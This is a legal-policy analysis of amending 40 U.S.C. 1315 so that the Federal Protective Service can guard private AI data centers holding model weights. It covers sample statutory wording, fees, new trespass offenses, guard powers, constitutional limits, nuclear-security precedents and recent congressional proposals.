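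FPS officers train for intruders like a lone gunman who climbs the fence. If six people came over the fence with rifles and explosives, the officers at the nearest posts would probably have to take cover and call a tactical team from the local police or the FBI. The doors of the server building would have to keep the attackers out until the team arrived.

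## What Congress would have to change

Congress could let FPS guard a private compute facility by making five changes to federal law. Drafting them is fairly simple, because most of the obstacles are a few words in section 1315. Deciding how much of their usual authority FPS officers should have on private land is harder.

| Change | Obstacle it removes | Result at the company's fence |
|---|---|---|
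| Add private compute facilities to subsection (a) | The Secretary may protect only property with a link to the federal government | The Secretary can lawfully post an officer at the gate |
| Add them to subsections (b), (c) and (e) | These cover only property that the government owns or occupies | The officer's designation covers the campus, and she can investigate a break-in |
| Create a procedure for designating facilities | Section 1315 has no way to choose a building | The officer and the public can tell which fence the law covers |
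| Let FPS charge the owner and keep the money | A company's payment would go to the Treasury | FPS can hire officers for the campus and need not take them from federal buildings |
| Make trespass and attacks at the site federal offenses | Climbing the fence breaks only state law | The officer can arrest the man as he climbs |

The sample wording that follows is only an illustration and comes from no bill. Congress's own drafters would add cross-references and exceptions.

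### A new class of facility

If Congress simply added private compute facilities to the list of protected property in subsection (a), an opponent could argue from the subsection's opening words that no agency had such a function to transfer in 2002. A separate sentence would avoid that argument:

> The Secretary may also protect a covered compute facility, and the people on it, while a designation under subsection (h) is in effect.

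The illustration uses "may" where the present text uses "shall". A duty would require the Secretary to protect every designated campus, even when federal buildings needed the officers more. Congress could leave the disputed word "secured" unchanged, because once the section expressly named private facilities, a court would have even less reason to read that word as covering them.

If Congress passed only that sentence, the Secretary could post an officer at the company's gate. The officer would be on official duty there, and could probably carry her gun and arrest anyone who committed a federal offense in front of her. But subsection (b)(1) of the U.S. Code text would still tie her designation to property that the government owns or occupies, which would give a defense lawyer a reason to challenge the arrest.

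The powers to investigate, make rules and enforce state law by agreement have the same limit. If the new sentence said "shall", the Secretary would be required to protect the campus but would have fewer powers there than at a rented Social Security office.

### Matching powers

Congress could close the gap with one more sentence:

> In subsections (b), (c), and (e), property that the Federal Government owns or occupies includes a covered compute facility.

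Subsection (d), on lending officers to other agencies, uses the same phrase but could stay as it is, because no agency would have charge of the campus.

As a side effect, the short sentence would let the department apply all of Part 139 to the campus through subsection (c), including the rules on signs, dogs and photography. A company's own employees could then commit a federal misdemeanor by taking a picture where the rules forbid it. Congress could avoid this by limiting the department to rules on entry, weapons and tampering with equipment. The department would also have to amend Part 139 so that the owner, not a federal tenant, posts the rules.

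Through subsection (b), the sentence would let officers work outside the fence to the extent necessary to protect the campus, possibly on a public road where people are protesting. Congress could add two safeguards that section 1315 lacks, both found in the Defense Department's law, 10 U.S.C. 2672. Under that law, the Attorney General's guidelines may set how far from the property officers can use their powers, and the Secretary of Defense must consult the local police before authorizing civilian officers to work off the property.

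Congress should probably also exclude the "other activities" power from work at private sites. An officer guarding a server building does not need that power, and a Secretary could use it to assign her tasks unrelated to the building.

### Choosing a facility

A new subsection (h) would say which facilities qualify and for how long:

> (1) The Secretary may designate a privately owned facility if—
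> (A) it stores the weights of an AI model whose theft or destruction would gravely harm national security;
> (B) private guards and local police cannot adequately protect it; and
> (C) its owner and its operator have asked for the designation in writing.
> (2) A designation lasts two years. The Secretary may renew it after a new review.
> (3) The Secretary shall end it within 30 days if the owner or the operator withdraws consent.

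Condition (A) would be the hardest to apply. A limit based on the computing used to train a model would be easy to check but could soon be out of date. The illustration relies instead on the Secretary's judgment, which can keep up with the technology but is easier to abuse. Requiring the Secretary to publish written findings, with any secret material in an annex for Congress, would make abuse harder.

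Nuclear plants are easier to identify than facilities that store model weights. The *Nuclear Infrastructure Security Act of 2003*, a House bill, defined a "designated nuclear facility" as any operating commercial nuclear power plant, plus any other licensed facility that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission chose to add. The commission already had a list of the plants because each one needs a federal license. An AI developer needs no federal license to store model weights, so the Secretary would have to examine facilities one at a time.

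The commission's rules on guards' weapons offer a partial answer. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the commission first names the eligible classes of site, and the license holder for a particular site may then apply. The Secretary of Homeland Security could likewise publish the criteria and wait for companies to apply, and their applications would also provide the written consent.

Condition (C) includes both an owner and an operator because AI developers often rent their data centers. Officers would need cooperation from the landlord, who controls the fence and the land, and from the developer, who controls the machines. If the building had other tenants, Congress would also have to decide whether those tenants could object.

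Unlike a nuclear plant, model weights are easy to copy. A developer could move its most valuable model to another building in an afternoon and leave FPS guarding older ones. It could also keep a second copy in a less secure building, where a well-informed thief would go instead. The designation should require the developer to report where it keeps each copy, and the Secretary should consider whether guarding one building would make much difference.

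To avoid a repeat of the dispute over the officers FPS sent to Portland in 2020, Congress could also require a written designation naming each officer before she starts work at a private site. Under section 2672, only the Secretary of Defense or the Deputy Secretary may designate officers, which keeps the chain of delegation short. The same rule would suit the designation of private facilities, since there would be few of them.

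The law should require signs, because an intruder needs some way to know that a fence marks a place with special federal protection. An attacker could also learn from the signs that the building matters, but this risk is probably acceptable because a campus of a million square feet with its own substation is hard to hide. The reasons for the designation could stay classified.

### Charging the owner

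Two sentences would let FPS charge the company and keep the payment:

> The Secretary shall charge the owner, in advance, the full cost of protecting the facility. Notwithstanding section 3302(b) of title 31, the Secretary shall credit the payments to the account that bears the cost, where they remain available for that purpose until spent.

The reference to section 3302(b) overrides the rule that would send the company's payments to the Treasury. The words about availability let FPS spend those payments on the campus, which the annual spending acts do not clearly allow. Full cost should include recruiting, training, equipment and supervisors. It should also include the cost of continuing to employ the officers hired for the campus if the company cancels. A year's payment in advance would give FPS time to find them other work.

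After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress considered charging private owners for federal guards. A Senate bill, S. 1746, would have created a federal security force for nuclear plants, funded by the plants' operators and general appropriations, according to Government Executive's *Nuclear agency opposes federalizing security workers* (2001). Public Citizen, a consumer group, reported that Senator Harry Reid, one of the bill's sponsors, estimated that the cost to the industry could reach $1 billion.

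A mixture of fees and appropriations would make less sense for AI companies, because the Federal Protective Service would guard a few sites rather than a whole industry, and the owners can afford the bill. Congress should also require that paid services not harm the agency's regular work, as it did for Customs and Border Protection.

### New federal offenses

Extending subsection (c) would partly solve the trespass problem. The department could then ban entry to closed areas of the campus, and the officer could arrest a man who climbed the fence in front of her. But the maximum sentence would be 30 days in jail.

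A separate offense would allow longer sentences and, less obviously, more arrests:

> Whoever knowingly enters a covered compute facility without lawful authority, past signs forbidding entry, shall be imprisoned for not more than one year, or not more than ten years if the person carries a dangerous weapon or intends to steal or destroy property there.

The extra arrests would come from making armed entry a felony, because an officer can arrest someone without a warrant for a felony she did not see. Suppose a camera records the armed man climbing the fence while the officer is on the far side of the campus. If armed entry is a felony, she can arrest him in the parking lot ten minutes later. If it is a misdemeanor, she has to get a warrant, call the local police, or wait for him to commit another federal offense.

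Congress would also need to make attacking a compute facility a federal crime. Existing federal law covers setting fire to the server building or trying to steal trade secrets, but usually not smashing the cooling system with a hammer. Federal law once had a similar gap for nuclear sites. In November 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2001) asked Congress to make it a federal crime to bring unauthorized weapons into licensed plants, and to extend the law against sabotage to more kinds of nuclear site. Its draft set a maximum of 20 years in prison for sabotage, or life if someone died. The commission complained that these proposals had been before Congress for at least 12 years. Congress adopted versions of both in the Energy Policy Act of 2005.

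Private power companies have similar protection. Under 18 U.S.C. 1366, a person who knowingly does more than $100,000 of damage to an energy facility faces up to 20 years in prison. Both laws apply regardless of who guards the site.

Congress could therefore create the offenses without making the other four changes. The FBI could investigate and federal prosecutors could bring charges, as they already do for arson. This would deter some people and avoid putting federal police on private land, but officers would not reach a facility any sooner.

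### Whether guards should have police powers

The five changes would leave all the federal police powers with employees of the Department of Homeland Security. Congress could decide later whether to extend those powers to contract guards, and three existing laws show how it might.

The nearest model for FPS's own contractors is 42 U.S.C. 2201(k), which lets the Energy Department authorize contract guards to carry firearms and make arrests. These guards may arrest only a person who is "within, or in direct flight from, the area of such offense". Their arrest power covers only laws about certain federal property and offenses under the atomic energy laws.

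That limit on place would work well at a data center. A PSO could chase a thief from the server building over the fence, but could not go to his apartment the next day. Congress would have to rewrite the limit on subject matter, because the company's servers are not federal property. It could restrict guards to enforcing the new trespass and attack offenses.

NASA's law is useful mainly for the conditions it places on arrests by guards. Sections 20133 and 20134 of title 51 of the U.S. Code require the Attorney General to approve the rules for these arrests. NASA's regulations require each guard to graduate from an accredited training course and be certified in writing by NASA's security office. Similar conditions would have made it harder for FPS to send untrained people to Portland in 2020.

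Only the third law, 42 U.S.C. 2201a, applies to guards at privately owned sites. It lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission authorize them to have weapons, including machine guns, that federal or state law would otherwise forbid. The guards must complete training and pass a fingerprint-based background check. The U.S. Code text gives them no power to arrest.

Congress probably left arrest power out of section 2201a on purpose. The commission's 2001 draft would have let guards at designated private plants make arrests for federal offenses, with the same location limit as in the Energy Department's law. Congress passed the section four years later without that power. The text includes no explanation, but Congress clearly regarded weapons and arrest powers as separable, and AI legislation could also separate them.

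Section 2201a also shows the risk of delay. Congress passed it in August 2005 but made it take effect only when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued guidelines with the Attorney General's approval. Those guidelines took effect in September 2009. The commission published its general rule, *Enhanced Weapons, Firearms Background Checks, and Security Event Notifications* (2023), more than 17 years after the law passed. A law for AI facilities should set a deadline for its guidelines, because the model weights it was meant to protect could otherwise be worthless before any guard had new powers.

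For now, Congress would do better to leave arrests to federal officers. FPS already has trouble supervising its contract guards, and someone wrongly arrested by a contract guard would find it harder to sue the United States than someone wrongly arrested by a federal officer. Guards at a private campus can still act under state law, and a federal officer on duty could make the arrest.

Private guards with ordinary pistols would be badly outmatched by a trained team attacking a data center. If the government concluded that such an attack might happen, authority to carry heavier weapons, like that in section 2201a, would help the guards more than a power to arrest. But it would also give machine guns to a private company's staff, perhaps near houses, so Congress should want strong evidence of the threat first.

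### The constitutional basis

Congress can make laws only under powers the Constitution gives it. The obvious one here is the power to regulate interstate and foreign commerce. A commercial data center sells computing to customers in many states, and the Supreme Court has accepted federal protection for much smaller properties. In Russell v. United States (1985), it held that the federal arson law covered a two-unit apartment building in Chicago because the owner rented it out.

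A badly written trespass offense might exceed Congress's commerce power. In United States v. Lopez (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on guns near schools because having a gun there was not an economic activity and the law required no link to interstate commerce. In Jones v. United States (2000), it held that the federal arson law did not cover a private home that its owner did not use for business.

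A company's server building is much closer to the Chicago apartments than to a private home. A facility that stores a research model the company has never sold would be a harder case, but Congress could likely cover it too, because the company would have bought chips and power to build the model and would probably hope to make money from it. Drafters could reduce the risk by requiring prosecutors to prove that the facility is used in, or affects, interstate or foreign commerce.

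The states, but not the federal government, have a general power to pass laws for public safety, usually called the police power. A federal trespass law covering every building that contains a computer would look like an attempt to take over that power, but a law covering a few designated sites would not, especially if state criminal law still applied there. Both governments could then prosecute an intruder, because the Supreme Court confirmed in Gamble v. United States (2019) that a state and the federal government may each punish the same conduct under their own laws.

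Congress could not order the county sheriff to help. In Printz v. United States (1997), the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that local police check the backgrounds of gun buyers, holding that Congress may not force state or local officers to run a federal program. Any agreement with local police would have to be voluntary, as agreements under subsection (e) already are.

Searches raise a more practical problem because the Fourth Amendment would apply to FPS officers on the campus just as it does elsewhere. The company could consent to officers walking through its halls, but not to a search of an employee's phone. Under Riley v. California (2014), police generally need a warrant to search a phone even after arresting its owner. Officers could make bag searches a condition of entry, as long as visitors were free to leave instead.

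Customers' data needs separate protection. A company that provides computing to the public often stores other people's messages and files, and the Stored Communications Act generally forbids it from giving their contents to the government without legal process. Officers can guard a server without reading what is on it. A sentence in the law saying so would reassure customers, some of whom might otherwise move their data elsewhere.

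If the company consents to nightly patrols inside its building, an officer may see evidence of a crime unrelated to any intruder, and she can generally act on what is in plain view. Private guards might report such evidence only to the company.

Requiring the owner's consent avoids a Fifth Amendment objection that Congress would face if it dropped the requirement. The amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes. In Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by giving union organizers access to it for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. A permanent federal post on a company's land would be a larger intrusion. The Court allowed exceptions, such as reasonable inspections that a business must accept to get a license, but a round-the-clock guard force would be hard to fit into them.

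### For and against using FPS

FPS already has much of what a new federal guard force would need, including nationwide arrest powers and approved guidelines for using them. When something goes wrong, the inspector general can investigate and a congressional committee can summon the director, whereas a company's guards answer mainly to the company. For a new force, Congress would have to create these powers and oversight arrangements from scratch, and they might be no better than the ones FPS already has.

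An AI company could also fairly argue that it should not have to fight off a foreign government's soldiers by itself. The 2003 nuclear bill directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to sort threats to plants by who should be responsible for them, and it made the federal government responsible for those from an "enemy of the United States".

That argument is sound, but it supports federal help against a specific threat better than it supports routine guarding by FPS. It also gives no reason to choose FPS over other federal forces. The Energy Department's protective forces train to defend fixed sites against armed teams, which FPS officers mostly do not.

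The main legal objection is that section 1315 is too broad. The Brennan Center has criticized it on this ground, and the criticism would be stronger if officers used these powers beside a private campus. Congress could partly address the objection by limiting how far from the fence officers may act and by excluding the "other activities" power. Officers would still have to judge when a loud crowd had become a threat to the building.

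Public police might also start to act for a private client. The officers would take orders from the Secretary, but they would work beside the company's managers every day, and the company would pay for them. Suppose a manager asked an officer to remove an employee who was handing out leaflets about safety problems. The employee might be trespassing, because an owner can usually withdraw permission to be on its land. If trespass were a federal crime there, the company could turn a workplace dispute into a federal arrest. Congress could prevent the worst cases by exempting people the company had let in from the trespass crime, unless they were stealing or causing damage.

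Charging the full cost would remove most, but not all, of the subsidy to the company. A federal designation might still lower the company's insurance premiums or help it win customers who worry about security. A smaller developer without a designation would get neither benefit, even if its own guards were excellent. The designation criteria could limit this unfairness by applying equally to any company whose model posed the same risk.

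The strain on FPS is harder to fix through legislative drafting. Fees could eventually pay for new officers, but until they finished training, FPS would have to move officers from federal buildings or delay protecting the campuses.

Congress faced a similar choice over nuclear plants. S. 1746 originally required a federal security force at every plant, even though private utilities owned them (American Nuclear Society, *Senate committee approves nuclear security bill*). The bill would have made more than 5,000 guards federal employees, over five times the number of officers FPS has today.

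Richard Meserve, the head of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, opposed the plan. He told a Senate committee that the private guards were well trained and tightly regulated, and that there had been no security failures to justify a new federal force, according to Government Executive's *NRC holds firm on keeping nuclear security forces private* (2002). He contrasted the plants with airports, where Congress had just put federal employees in charge of screening passengers. The later version of the bill set up a task force to study nuclear security. Its last major action was in November 2002, according to ProPublica's *Nuclear Security Act of 2002*, and the guards stayed private.

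Only half of Meserve's argument applies to AI data centers. No armed intruders are known to have got past a data center's guards and taken model weights, so there is no failure for a federal force to correct. But data center guards are not tightly regulated, as nuclear plant guards are. The 2005 Act, for example, requires the commission to stage mock attacks on nuclear plants at least once every three years.

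The nuclear precedent therefore supports a federal standard for private guards, with tests and penalties, more than it supports sending in FPS. No federal agency now has the authority to write and enforce such a standard for AI developers, and creating that authority would be a bigger change than amending section 1315. But the standard would address the risk of an armed attack more directly, because guards who have practiced at the site would be there when the attack began.

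FPS would fit best in a limited role. Congress could let the Secretary designate a private facility for FPS protection for a few weeks in response to a specific threat, at the owner's request and expense. FPS would then have clear authority in an emergency instead of relying on the doubtful "other activities" argument, and it would not be committed to guarding private facilities permanently.

### Bills and proposals in 2025 and 2026

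A limited search found no bill or published proposal from 2025 or 2026 to post federal guards at AI sites. Congress has begun to consider the physical security of data centers, but the proposals have mostly concerned planning and who should be in charge.

The closest bill is the *Data Infrastructure Risk Reduction Act*, H.R. 8711, which Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia introduced on May 7, 2026. It would give the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, 180 days to produce a strategy for protecting data centers and the communities around them. The strategy could recommend federal guards but could not give them any legal powers.

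Subramanyam represents part of Northern Virginia. In his office's *Rep. Subramanyam Introduces Bill to Protect Homes and Property Near Data Centers* (2026), he says that some of his constituents live within 100 feet of a data center and points to attacks on data centers in the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East. He is as concerned about the neighbors as about the machines. Armed guards would do little to protect a family living next to a data center from a drone attack on it.

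He has also proposed a wider plan that would make large facilities pay for stronger security around themselves and nearby infrastructure, according to Fox 5 DC's *Virginia congressman shares proposal calling for regulation of data centers*. The principle is the same as charging an owner for FPS officers, although a company could presumably meet the requirement with private guards.

Experts told a House Homeland Security subcommittee in 2026 that the federal government should do more to prevent attacks on data centers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats*. Subcommittee members considered whether data centers should become a separate critical infrastructure sector, SC Media reports. Supporters hope this would make one agency clearly responsible for assessing risks and coordinating with the industry. That would help companies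 know whom to call, but creating a new sector would not change section 1315.

In June 2026, the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* called for a federal framework to update data center security for AI, and identified physical attacks as a growing danger. The Heritage Foundation's *Congress Should Stop Researching Data Center Threats and Start Protecting Them* also urges action, but the threats it discusses include solar storms and electromagnetic pulses, which call for shielding and spare equipment rather than police.

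H.R. 8711 will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Saxena (2026), in *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress*, reports that Representative Greg Landsman of Ohio plans to combine his proposals on electricity costs, water, secrecy agreements and land use into one large bill in the next Congress. His proposals do not cover federal guards, but a member who wanted to amend section 1315 could try to add the changes to a bill of that size.
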